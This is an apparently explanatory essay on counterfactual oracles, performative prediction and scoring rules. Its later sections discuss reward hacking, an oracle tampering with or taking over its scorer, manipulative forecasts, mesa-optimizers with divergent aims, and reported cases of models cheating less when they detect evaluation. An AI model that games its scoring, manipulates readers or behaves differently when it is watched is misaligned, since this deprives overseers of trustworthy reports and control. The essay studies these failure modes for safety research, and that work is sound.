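Only the stable forecast matches the actual chance of heads once people have read it. The optimal forecast overstates that chance by almost 7 percentage points, but it still has the smallest squared error. It pushes the coin towards certainty, which makes the outcome easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds.

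Retraining does not always reach a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single one if

s < γ/β

where s is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far they shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The other two quantities describe the loss. It curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, and β limits how quickly its gradient can change. When the model is a single number and the loss is the squared error, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition becomes s < 1. The outcome has to move by less than the forecast does. For the fictional companies s is 0.6, so each round of retraining leaves 60% of the gap between the forecast and its stable value.

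If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Whether the forecasts settle also depends on the size of the training steps. If μ(z) = 4z(1 − z), a learner that adopts each outcome as its next forecast behaves chaotically, but one that forecasts a running average moves in ever smaller steps and settles at 0.75 from almost any starting point. Armstrong had worried that an averaging learner might not settle in this case.

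Perdomo and colleagues also show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data are not very sensitive to the model and the loss is sufficiently curved, which limits how much a forecaster can gain by manipulation in these cases. A stable model is the best available response to the data it helped to create, but its forecasts may still be poor. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), points out that the convergence theorem does not require accurate prediction to be possible.

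The difference between stable and optimal forecasts is larger when several forecasts confirm themselves. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. After readers react, the true probability is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Announcing a forecast of 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9 makes the true probability of a run equal to the forecast. Retraining leads to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it. A system that searches for the best quadratic score instead announces that a run is certain. The true probability then rises to about 0.95, and the expected squared error is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

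Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this kind of dishonesty is typical. For a broad class of randomly chosen reactions to a forecast, there is almost surely no forecast strictly between 0 and 1 that is both self-confirming and score-maximizing. Proper scoring rules can make the inaccuracy as small as desired when a question has two possible outcomes, but not when it has three or more. Even with two outcomes, the rules that do this are impractical because they make accuracy enormously more important at some probabilities than at others.

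The training algorithm determines whether a system trained on read answers behaves like the retrained newspaper or the score-maximising one. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study algorithms that treat the outcome as a constant when they calculate how to improve the forecast. These algorithms, which include Armstrong's averaging learner, lead to self-confirming forecasts without favouring the most predictable one. But developers can lose this property without noticing. An algorithm that tries random forecasts and learns which score well will find the forecast that scores best when its own effect on the outcome is included. A search over training settings may do the same if it keeps the setting that had the smallest total error in use.

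The best argument for sealing the answers is that independent labels give both kinds of algorithm the same target forecast. The designers then do not have to prove that their training process never rewards influence within an episode.

### Scoring predictors against each other

Alice can ask what would happen under each action she might take in response to the answer, instead of hiding it. The prediction affects the outcome through her choice of action, so a prediction about a given action doesn't depend on how she reacts. But she can check only the prediction for the action she takes.

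*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit where a certain type of patient has 90% mortality with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. If a predictor reports both figures honestly, the hospital gives extra care, and the predictor's expected penalty under the quadratic score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely reports that extra care raises mortality to 95%, the hospital gives ordinary care, and the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The false report lowers the penalty because outcomes are easier to predict at 90% mortality than at 20%, and nobody tests the false figure because the hospital doesn't give extra care.

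Hudson's remedy uses at least two predictors and rewards each one with the difference between its own score and the average score of the others. The rewards add up to zero. If the hospital chooses an action with more predictable results, every honest predictor's score rises by the same amount and the differences stay at zero, so no predictor gains by steering the choice.

Lying also becomes a disadvantage. The hospital considers only the most favourable prediction for each action. Suppose one predictor predicts 95% mortality with extra care and the other predicts 20%. The hospital gives extra care, and 20% of the patients die. The honest predictor has an expected penalty of 0.16 and the liar one of about 0.72, so the liar loses about 0.56 and the honest predictor gains the same amount. If both predictors tell the same lie, either can improve its score by switching to the truth.

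Hudson proves that the decision maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no predictor can do better by changing only its own report. This avoids a limit Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010, that no scoring rule for a single predictor can guarantee the best action unless the decision maker's preferences are built into the rule. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum rules provide this guarantee, so honesty of this kind is unlikely to arise by accident.

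The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight background variables. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker favoured the actions with the best predictions. Hudson deliberately let the training gradient run through the decision so that the models could learn to steer it. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to steer it and became the most accurate about the actions taken. However, their accuracy over all actions rose and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision maker did better.

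Hudson also took models that had already learned to steer and compared removing the gradient that ran through the decision with two forms of zero-sum training. Training a model against an identical copy of itself had about the same effect as removing the gradient. When the competitors were two slightly different predictions from the same model, produced by randomly switching off parts of the network, the steering faded faster and further. Hudson suggests that small disagreements help because the more accurate predictor gains if the decision maker chooses the action on which they differ.

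The method needs no sealed answers, and every action taken can supply a label. Its predictions also describe what will happen after Alice acts on them. But the main theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities, although the experiments suggest that modest disagreement does no harm. The list of actions must also cover every way the prediction can affect the outcome. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a predictor can still influence which dish the diner orders. Finer lists help, and Hudson shows that repeated halving can search them quickly, with about 20 comparisons for a million actions. However, a company's share price depends on how thousands of investors react, and it is hard to see who would list everything they might jointly do, or choose from that list.

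### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody learned its answer. People who consult an oracle know they will read the answer, so that assumption is false from the moment they ask. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes a situation that will not occur. Heitzig regards the answer's influence on the outcome as the reason for consulting an oracle, and wants to remove only the oracle's freedom to choose among self-confirming answers.

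For example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. If the oracle announces 0.1, everyone is discouraged and the chance of success becomes 0.1. Announcing 0.9 is also self-fulfilling, as is 0.8, though 0.8 is only precariously so. An oracle that picks one of these numbers is making a decision about the founder's future, and her question gives it no basis for that decision.

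Heitzig proposes that the oracle should report a set of probabilities, C, that satisfies

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

Here f(C′) is the probability of success if people hear the answer C′ and act on it. The equation requires C to contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted all or part of the answer. One of the parts is the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, so C always includes the probability of success without a forecast. Several sets may satisfy the equation, and the oracle must report the smallest. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest set exists, so only one answer is allowed.

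The result is simplest if answers have to be intervals and people's reactions meet three conditions. A higher forecast must never lower the outcome, the reaction must have no sudden jumps, and the reaction to a range must lie within the range of reactions to the individual numbers in it. The answer then runs from the outcome without a forecast to the self-confirming forecast that repeated retraining would reach from there. For the company with a baseline profit of 6, the oracle would report "between 6 and 10.5", where 6 is the counterfactual oracle's answer and 10.5 is the retrained learner's.

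With less regular reactions, the answer can be awkward. In Heitzig's worked version of the startup, the chance of success without a forecast is 0.4, and ambiguous answers unsettle the founder. The smallest set then contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, although both would come true if the oracle announced them. Heitzig offers a variant that must include every self-confirming number, but its answer here is "between 0.1 and 0.9", which would not help the founder much.

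The construction also assumes the oracle can estimate f for every answer it might give. Heitzig suggests training a network to predict the outcome of any hypothetical report and having a fixed search procedure outside the network choose the report. The network could then improve its score only by predicting accurately, provided that no gradient runs back through the choice. But each episode supplies a label only for the report the oracle made, and Heitzig lists estimating the reactions to all other reports as an open problem. Sealed episodes could supply one of the missing values, because when nobody reads the answer, the outcome shows how people behave without a forecast. The search for the smallest set starts from that value.

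## What random selection guarantees

Sealing an answer stops the oracle from improving its score by changing the outcome, but it also means that training never checks the answers people use. With ε at 0.01, Alice acts on 99 of every 100 answers, and training scores only the remaining one. Random selection gives her a reason to think that the oracle does as well on those 99 as on the one it is scored on.

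### Christiano's argument

In a post on training data hosted on Arbital, Christiano argues that any question may become a training example, and that the choice is made after the learner has answered and cannot be predicted by the learner. He concludes that there can't be "any noticeable difference between the training and test data", which here are the scored and read episodes. A learner that behaves well in scored episodes must therefore behave well in read ones.

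Every question has to be eligible for the random draw. If Alice exempted questions about banks, the oracle could answer them arbitrarily badly without lowering its score.

The draw comes after the answer so that the oracle has no result to react to. In Christiano's older Arbital post about the biased coin, the system flips the coin before making its prediction, and he assumes only that the predictor can't tell the outcome. The two orders are statistically equivalent as long as the result stays secret. Drawing afterwards is safer because no result exists to leak while the oracle is answering.

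If the oracle can't predict the draw, it also can't have noticed any subtler clues to it. For example, if scored questions tended to be longer than the others, an oracle that noticed this could guess the draw better than chance. The guarantee holds as long as the oracle can't predict the draw, even if someone else could. Most computers produce random numbers by a fixed calculation, so anyone who knew the formula and its starting value could predict every draw.

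### The same argument as a randomised trial

Because the held-out episodes are chosen at random, they do not differ systematically from the other episodes in anything that was settled before the draw. Random assignment in a drug trial likewise keeps the groups of patients from differing systematically in age, health or anything else settled before the assignment.

Let h be the history so far, q the question and o the answer. Let F⁰ be the outcome that follows if the draw selects the episode, including the effects of whatever Alice does without an answer. Alice observes F⁰ only in scored episodes, but it is well defined for read episodes too, as the outcome that would have followed if the draw had gone the other way. Christiano's premises then amount to

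P(E | h, q, o, F⁰) = ε

This means that the chance of selection is the same whatever the question, the answer and the unread outcome. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a particular unread outcome f in a scored episode is

P(F⁰ = f | h, q, o, E) = ε · P(F⁰ = f | h, q, o) / ε = P(F⁰ = f | h, q, o)

For a read episode, 1 − ε replaces ε above and below the line and cancels in the same way. If ℓ(F⁰, o) is the loss, then

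𝔼[ℓ(F⁰, o) | h, q, o, E] = 𝔼[ℓ(F⁰, o) | h, q, o, not E]

For any history, question and answer, the expected loss against the unread outcome is the same in both groups. By the same cancellation, the questions and answers have the same distribution in both groups, so the expected loss averaged over all questions is also the same.

The derivation does not assume independent labelling. If the size of the sealed file revealed something about the forecast and people acted on it, the oracle could still lower its loss by influencing the label. The average loss on scored episodes would then correctly describe the loss that read episodes would have had under the same leak, but both losses would be misleadingly small. Alice therefore needs independent labels as well as random selection.

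The loss in the formula is computed on the sealed answer, which the oracle gave before it trained on the episode. Suppose the oracle forecasts a price of 94, the price turns out to be 40, and after training it answers 41 to the same question. The first answer's squared error of 2,916 is evidence about the forecasts that Alice is reading, while the second answer's squared error of 1 shows only that the oracle has memorised an example. "Behaves well on training data" therefore has to mean that the oracle gave good answers the first time it saw each question.

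### Changing conditions and spurious correlations

A training set collected once goes out of date. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) introduces *Daily Oracle*, a benchmark of forecasting questions generated automatically from each day's news. Language models' accuracy on the benchmark fell over time, on average by 21.55% on true-or-false questions and 11.33% on multiple-choice questions. Giving the models more recent news articles improved their answers, but the decline continued.

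With a counterfactual oracle, today's scored questions are a random sample of today's questions. If interest rates rise and heavily indebted companies begin to fail, scored episodes will include those failures. The oracle forecasts what happens when no one reads its answer. If those forecasts get worse, its average score drops by the same amount, and training starts to correct them.

Random selection deals with spurious correlations in the same way. Suppose the failed companies in a fixed dataset come from an old paper archive and the healthy ones from an electronic register. A model could learn to predict failure whenever accounts are scanned, which would work very well on the dataset but be useless for companies that all file electronically. If Alice instead scores a random sample of the questions she asks, that sample contains scanned and electronic accounts in the same proportions as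 the questions whose answers she reads, so a rule that fails on those questions also fails when it is scored.

Christiano usually imagines a learner that tracks the order of events, so it can follow a trend or anticipate a change. The guarantee doesn't depend on this ability but still holds for a learner that has it, because the derivation compares episodes that share the same history.

For the same reason, the guarantee does not extend from last month's scored episodes to this month's read ones. Dai warns that an oracle built with 2019 techniques might perform very badly while still adjusting to a change, "possibly in a malign way". At ε = 0.01, people read an average of 99 answers under the new conditions before the first scored episode, and one example may not be enough to correct the oracle.

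Christiano claims only that a human-level online learner is unlikely to "predictably behave badly" because of spurious correlations. If past scored episodes reveal a pattern in its errors, a learner that capable should find the pattern and correct for it. A change that nobody could have foreseen will still cause errors.

### The outcome that nobody observes

When people read the answer, the resulting outcome, F¹, can differ greatly from F⁰, the outcome when nobody reads it. The guarantee covers the loss against F⁰. Armstrong and O'Rourke's network still made large errors on read episodes after its error on scored episodes had disappeared, even though random selection had worked perfectly. Its published forecasts were as accurate as its sealed ones about what would have happened if nobody had read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well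 the reward is calibrated when nobody reads them.

The draw also lets Alice measure this gap. Her trial's treatment is reading the answer, and its control group is the scored episodes, so the difference between the two groups' average outcomes estimates the average effect of publication. The 26 fictional companies earn 12.5 on average when nobody sees the forecast and 16.25 when a perfect counterfactual forecast is published, so publication adds 3.75. This comparison isn't used to train the oracle, but it lets Alice see how far the forecasts are from what happens when they are published. She should make the comparison separately for different kinds of question, since publication might raise some outcomes and lower others, and these effects could cancel out in an overall average.

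The problem matters less in counterfactual oversight, because there the system should predict the verdict a person would give if consulted, even though the person never gives it.

An oracle can also perform equally badly in both groups. For example, one that answers 0 to every question has the same large expected loss in each. Christiano accepts that a system with a weak understanding of people will make mistakes that a human overseer would have caught. With random selection, these mistakes occur at the same rate in the scored episodes as in the others. Removing them requires a capable learner and enough examples.

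### Averages and rare failures

An oracle can have a low average loss and still occasionally cause a disaster. If it gives 9,999 good forecasts and then, instead of a share price, outputs a message that persuades Alice to do something ruinous, its average loss remains low. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from the problem that developers usually train systems for good average performance, which can fail to control the probability of rare and very harmful events.

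To see how slowly random scoring finds such failures, assume that the scoring program recognises every harmful answer that the draw selects. This assumption is generous, because scoring can miss some harmful answers. An answer that contains a message instead of a price gets a terrible score, but a forecast that is harmful to read gets a good score if it correctly predicts what happens when nobody reads it. More scoring will not reveal that harm.

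Each harmful answer has a probability ε of landing in a scored episode. The chance that people read exactly k harmful answers before the draw selects one is (1 − ε)ᵏ · ε, and the mean of this distribution is

(1 − ε) / ε

At ε = 0.01, people read an average of 99 harmful answers before the draw selects one, though the number varies widely. More than half the time, the draw selects one of the first 69, but about 5% of the time people read at least 298 before it selects any.

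If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, an episode is both harmful and scored with probability 0.0001 × 0.01, or one in a million. The chance that a million episodes contain no scored failure is

(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37

After a million episodes with ε = 0.01, the program has scored about 10,000 answers. There is a 37% chance that it has found nothing wrong with any of them, while people have read about 99 harmful answers from the other episodes. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates, using the same ε and number of episodes and assuming that the oracle's failure rate stays constant.

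| Share of answers that are harmful | Harmful answers people read, on average | Chance that no scored answer is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 990 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 99% |

None of this contradicts Christiano's guarantee. Harmful answers occur at the same rate in both groups, but the read group is 99 times larger. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes the same difficulty with ordinary safety tests. A test set typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure that never occurs in testing can therefore occur in use, even if both sets of queries come from the same distribution.

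Whether this matters depends on how much damage one answer can do. If a small number of answers can't cause lasting harm, Alice can tolerate 99 bad ones while the oracle learns, and the average is the right thing to watch. If a single answer can do irreparable damage, the first scored failure will probably come too late. Raising ε helps only to a limited extent, because even at ε = 0.5, when Alice gives up half her answers, people read an average of one harmful answer before the draw selects one.

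Jones and colleagues offer a way to get more information from each query. Instead of recording whether one output was harmful, they estimate the probability p that the query produces a harmful output. Queries that have never yet caused a failure still differ in this probability, and the most dangerous ones follow a pattern. If each query gets a score

ψ = −log(−log p)

then, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls roughly along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to find the score that only one query in n would exceed. They tested this on four Claude models with requests for instructions for making dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low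 34% of the time.

Alice could apply the method by running her oracle many times on every scored question and keeping all the answers sealed. She could then see a risk growing before any failure occurred. This would work only if the oracle's answers vary by chance, since rerunning an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question adds no information. A line fitted to ten points may also miss a kind of failure that none of the scored questions comes close to triggering.

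The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating the probability of failure from the network's structure instead of by sampling, because if failures are rare enough, even billions of samples may not contain one. If a catastrophe required 20 independent internal features to be active at once, and each was active 1% of the time, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure directly. In the center's experiments, however, these methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, which tests suspicious inputs more often and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling.

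Finding examples of rare behaviour efficiently is still an open problem. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for generating realistic transcripts in which a language model shows a given unwanted behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the model until it has real examples and then trains a copy of the model on them. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs, this baseline needs about 10,000 samples per example.

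### When the oracle can predict the draw

The equal losses in the derivation depend on the oracle having no clue to the draw. Let x be everything it can observe when it answers, and s(x) the probability that the draw selects the episode, given x. The gap between the average loss on scored episodes and the average over all episodes is then

𝔼[ℓ | E] − 𝔼[ℓ] = Cov(s(x), ℓ) / ε

Cov is the covariance, which is negative if episodes with smaller losses tend to be more likely to be scored. With an unpredictable draw, s(x) always equals ε and the gap is zero. Because the covariance is divided by ε, even a small difference in the chance of selection can make the scored average badly unrepresentative when scoring is rare.

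In practice the clue may come from Alice's own priorities. She will not want to lose the answer to an important question, so she might lower the scoring probability for such questions. Suppose that 90% of her questions are routine and are scored with probability 0.011, while the other 10% are important and are scored with probability 0.001. The overall rate is still 0.01. If the oracle gets 1% of routine questions and 20% of important ones wrong, its true error rate is 2.9%. But 99% of the scored questions are routine, so the error rate on scored episodes is only 1.2%.

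Alice can correct this if she knows the probabilities. Dividing each scored loss by the probability that its question would be scored brings the estimate back to 2.9%. If she uses the same weights in training, a mistake on an important question adds as much to the training loss, on average, as a mistake on a routine one, although the weights also make the training signal noisier. Weighting can't help with questions that have no chance of being selected for scoring. Questions that seem urgent have no chance if Alice always opens their sealed answers regardless of the draw.

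A question's wording can also reveal whether it might be scored. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the oracle to questions that Alice can specify fully, because an automatic system has to score the answers. If she also asks vaguer questions and leaves them out of the draw, their vagueness shows that they will never be scored. Timing has the same effect if Alice runs the draw only at weekends, when she can most easily do without an answer. The guarantee would then cover only the oracle's weekend forecasts.

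If clues such as the day of the week predict whether an answer will be scored or read, a learner that ignores them still trains on an unrepresentative sample. A learner that uses them can also give one kind of answer when scoring is likely and another when readers are likely. Supervised training neither rewards nor corrects worse answers on unscored episodes, so the learner's behavior there depends on the objective it has learned.

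Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that language models can often distinguish a test from real use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tentatively found that one model cheated on a task in 34% of runs, and in 7% of runs when the prompt mentioned that the task measured behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that a model's belief about what a test measures can affect its behaviour more than being told that it is a test.

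A properly run random draw removes the usual clues that an episode will be scored, because every scored episode begins as a question Alice wants answered. An artificial test has to imitate such a question and may do so poorly.

Follow-up questions can still reveal the draw. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow several questions to share a single erasure, with the reward

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m))

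If two questions share a draw, and Alice makes the draw after the first answer, reads that answer, and refers to it in the second question, the oracle can infer that neither answer will be scored. Two oracles may also share a draw so that their forecasts are withheld together. If one oracle's input includes news of the other's forecast before it has answered, it can likewise infer the result of the draw. With a shared draw, Alice therefore has to collect every answer before drawing. With separate draws, she can ask follow-up questions freely, because the result of one draw carries no information about the next.

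## What the equivalence shows about safety

An oracle can lower its measured loss without forecasting better if it changes the outcome or interferes with the scoring. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, getting a good score in a way the system's designers did not intend. Dai treats self-confirming predictions as one form of it. In his post, he argued that supervised training on sealed answers rules out reward hacking altogether.

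Nobody reads the oracle's answer in a held-out episode. A program scores it only by its squared difference from the true outcome, so the oracle can lower its loss only by forecasting better, not by writing a persuasive message.

The gradient for a single scored episode fits this argument. With the quadratic score, it is

∇(F − o)² = 2(o − F) · ∇o

Each adjustment moves the answer o towards the recorded outcome F, and a wider gap produces a larger adjustment.

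Much of the safety depends on the scoring program being simple. Subtraction is enough to score a predicted share price, but people would also like to ask questions that need answers in prose. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger submitted a scheme in which a person answers the question, consulting the oracle only on subquestions. An automated system, such as a language model, then measures how far the oracle's sealed answer is from the person's.

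Comparing the meanings of two texts is much harder than subtracting two numbers. A language model used to make the comparison will sometimes give a bad answer a good score, and training will tend to produce answers that exploit those mistakes, because they lower the loss. Dai's argument is therefore stronger when the oracle predicts a number, such as a price, than when it predicts a text, such as an essay.

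### Turner's objection and Christiano's reply

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied that Dai was assuming a great deal. The loss is computed by a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so the number it produces may not be the one its designers intended. Turner compared making the scorer hard to hack with *boxing*, or confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow channel. In both cases, he wrote, "you're still running a system that is looking for ways to hurt you."

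Dai asked whether an oracle could give itself a loss of zero if its answer stayed in a memory buffer until a simple program compared it with an independent label. He thought this was much less likely than reward hacking under reinforcement learning, or under supervised learning where people produce the labels after seeing the answer.

In a separate forum discussion, a participant pointed out that keeping the answer sealed prevents people from checking it for signs of tampering. They could read it once the score is final and the label can no longer change, but by then any tampering would have succeeded, and the answer might contain a message for whoever inspects it.

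Christiano answered Turner's objection differently, saying that gradient descent does not optimise for hacking the scorer. If a model overwrites the stored label with its own answer, o − F and the gradient are both zero, so training leaves the model unchanged. Tampering can therefore preserve a model that already tampers, but it does not make training produce one. Christiano accepted that an oracle that hacked its scorer would stop being updated, but said that the same is true of a model that interferes with its training in any other way or copies itself to another machine.

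Reinforcement learning has no such protection. Suppose an oracle usually gets a reward of −324, and one of its outputs happens to corrupt the scorer and earns 0. A typical algorithm compares each reward with the usual one. Because this reward is 324 higher, the algorithm makes the output more likely after a single accident.

If the scorer can be hacked, then, the supervised procedure and the reward formula are no longer equivalent, and Dai's supervised version is safer.

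Some training methods combine supervised and reinforcement learning. In the contest thread, Christiano imagined a model that takes random internal steps before answering, with training that makes those steps more likely whenever the loss is lower than predicted. Developers now use broadly similar training for language models that reason in writing. If one of the steps corrupted the scorer, this training would reinforce that step, even if the final comparison was a simple subtraction.

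Christiano classed Turner's concern as a problem of *inner alignment*, which means getting a model's aim to match the criterion used to select it in training, such as low loss on scored episodes. A selected model may pursue a different aim that happened to produce low losses during training.

### Three aims that fit the same training

A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained model that itself searches for outputs that serve some aim. To check that he had understood Christiano, Dai described two mesa-optimizers that the training might produce. One minimises the true loss, the actual distance between its answer and the label, while the other minimises the computed loss, the number the scoring machine reports. They behave identically in every training episode without hacking, so telling them apart would require some other technique, such as examining the models' internals.

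Dai first thought that getting the model with the true-loss aim would fully answer Turner. He then noticed that this model could also reduce the true loss by changing the label. It would have to break out of its confinement to do so, which might be impossible, but it would still search for a way out. The table applies the three aims to the company from the earlier example, whose expected share price is 94 if nobody publishes a forecast.

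| What the oracle minimises | Its forecast if it can only answer | If it could overwrite the scorer's result | If it could control the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true loss, taking the outcome as given | 94 | Leaves the result alone | Leaves the price alone |
| The computed loss | 94 | Sets the result to zero | Controls the price if that is the easiest way to a zero result |
| The true loss, by any means | 94 | Leaves the result alone | Makes the price match its forecast |

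Further training on the same kind of episode will not separate them. The average gradient for this question is

𝔼[2(o − F)] · ∇o = 2(o − 94) · ∇o

which is zero for any model that answers 94, whatever its reason for answering 94. Other features of training, such as the starting point and a preference for simpler models, may favour one aim over another, but the loss does not.

Dai concluded that designers need a model that tries to forecast accurately and behaves as though its answers can't affect the label, even when they can. This seemed to him "a rather unnatural kind of agent", and he asked whether training could be made to converge on one. He also added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind about the claim that reward hacking and self-confirming predictions can't happen.

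### Incentives and selection

In the contest thread, Dai and Christiano had already disagreed about how to reason about such systems. Dai worried that Hubinger's scheme would let an oracle answering the main question influence the oracles answering the subquestions. Christiano thought that speculating about what the oracles would gain was "a doomed game" and wanted to reason from selection instead of incentives.

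Someone arguing from incentives claims that having a certain property is the best way to get a high reward, so a model trying to get a high reward will have it. Christiano's example of the reasoning he did not want was that the oracle won't manipulate because manipulation doesn't help it get a high reward. This reasoning assumes that the trained model is trying to get a high reward. Someone arguing from selection has to show that some model in the available class has the property, and that training will find one that does.

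Hubinger came across a clear case in which the two kinds of argument give different results. He wanted to stop copies of an oracle from cooperating to make one another's questions easier. His idea was to subtract from each answer's loss the average loss on the other scored questions in the same group, so that the losses would add up to zero and the copies would gain nothing as a group. But the subtracted amount, c, does not depend on the answer being trained, so

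∇(L − c) = ∇L

A model that took the new rule into account and chose its outputs to minimize loss would have a reason to stop cooperating. But gradient descent makes the same adjustments with or without the rule, so it produces the same model. Hudson's zero-sum training, described earlier, did change what the models learned, because the gradient ran through the decision that the predictions influenced.

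Several conclusions about the counterfactual oracle still hold when argued from what training selects for. Training pushes the forecasts towards the expected unread outcome, and a large enough network with enough data should get close to it, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's network did. Training also gives no advantage to forecasts that work by changing readers' behaviour, because scored episodes have no readers, and this holds for reinforcement learning too. If an oracle regularly gives manipulative forecasts that are poor predictions of the unread outcome, some of them will occur in scored episodes, and training will correct the oracle.

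Neither the incentive argument nor the selection argument shows that the finished oracle will never manipulate anyone. The incentive argument assumes that the oracle has learned to pursue only its reward in the current episode. The selection argument covers only behaviour that occurs in scored episodes and raises the loss there. It does not rule out a model that forecasts well until it gets a chance to take over the scoring machine, or one that chooses the more manipulative of two answers that score equally well.

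For tampering, the selection argument is more reassuring than the incentive argument. The incentive argument makes the design look dangerous, because a model that pursues the computed loss has an incentive to tamper whenever it can. But supervised training doesn't push models towards tampering. Turner was right about what a certain kind of model would do, and Christiano was right about what training favours.

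Hubinger wrote in the contest thread that most mesa-optimizers would care about more than the counterfactual case. He concluded that anyone who had to train a counterfactual oracle, instead of specifying its objective directly, was in trouble from the start. He gave no evidence about how often training produces such mesa-optimizers.

### What low loss leaves undecided

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who also wrote the post on stop-gradients, examine several kinds of predictor that fit the same training data but behave differently in use. They mainly consider an oracle trained on historical data, where its own predictions never affected the outcomes. They want the oracle to be *consequence-blind*, meaning that it chooses what to predict without considering any effect the prediction might have.

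An oracle asked about a world in which nobody reads its forecast can still choose its answer for the effect it will have in the world where people do. Rubi and Johannes compare this to asking someone whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The person knows that the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer that impresses friends. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a counterfactual oracle is safer than an ordinary one only to the extent that it is consequence-blind, meaning that it does not choose its answers for their effects.

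An oracle that reports its honest probabilities and one that maximises its expected score give the same answers if the scoring rule is proper and they can't influence the outcomes. Their answers can differ when people read the forecast. Suppose that announcing either an 80% or a 30% chance of some event would make that the true probability. The expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the first forecast and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the second, so the score maximiser announces 80%. The honest reporter has no preference between the two and would need some other way to choose.

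Rubi and Johannes think that training may favour the honest reporter because it is simpler. The honest reporter and the score maximiser both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score maximiser also has to calculate which report would score best, and this extra work never improves the result in training. This also partly answers Dai's worry about an unnatural agent. A model that just reports its estimate doesn't need to act as if it has no influence, because it isn't choosing its answer to minimise anything. Rubi and Johannes do not test whether training actually favours the honest reporter.

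Another pair of predictors may behave differently after making a forecast. One tries to give the best forecast it can at the time, while the other tries to make its forecast turn out right, which could include influencing the outcome. They perform equally well on historical data because the second has no opportunity to influence those outcomes.

A counterfactual oracle may be able to influence the labels used to score it. Suppose Monday's sealed forecast of Friday's share price is selected for scoring, and on Wednesday people ask the oracle about a related company and read its answer. If the oracle could work out its Monday forecast, it might choose its Wednesday answer to push the price towards that forecast. Monday's label would then depend on Monday's forecast, even though nobody had read the forecast. Sealing a forecast makes the label independent of it only if the forecast can't influence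 the label through the oracle's other answers.

The designers could instead remove the oracle's knowledge that people read its predictions. Rubi and Johannes would prefer this to an oracle that knows its situation but answers about a different one, because a system unaware of its influence has no reason to use it. But such an oracle is much harder to build. Developers would have to find and remove this knowledge from the network, or censor the training data so thoroughly that the system could not infer it. The system might infer it even from a fact as ordinary as "machines can make predictions".

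The need for training labels also limits the choice of counterfactual. A world where no oracle can exist would exclude the influence of other oracles' forecasts too, but it never occurs, so no one can get labels from it. Designers can get labels from erasure because they occasionally make it happen. Rubi and Johannes observe that some counterfactuals people do not know how to train for are safer than the ones they do.

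In peralice's 2026 experiment, a model cheated less often when its prompt mentioned measurement. This suggests that behaviour during measurement can be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, though we can't tell from the result what aim the model had learned. The random draw removes that kind of cue, but not other differences in circumstances, such as a rare chance to reach the scoring machine.

### The other problems on Dai's list

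Besides inner alignment and changing conditions, Dai's post lists three problems that he considers unsolved. He says they aren't specific to counterfactual oracles, but that because of them, Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper is wrong or misleading when it calls its two designs "both safe and useful."

#### Outsiders who might alter the training signal

Dai calls the first problem "benign induction". An oracle might come to believe that it is probably in a simulation, and that whoever runs the simulation will change its training signal at some particular moment. Consider two hypotheses. Under A, the labels always come from ordinary events. Under B, they come from ordinary events until next Tuesday, when the simulators begin to reward a different answer. Both predict the data so far equally well, so Bayes' rule gives

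P(B | data) / P(A | data) = P(B) / P(A)

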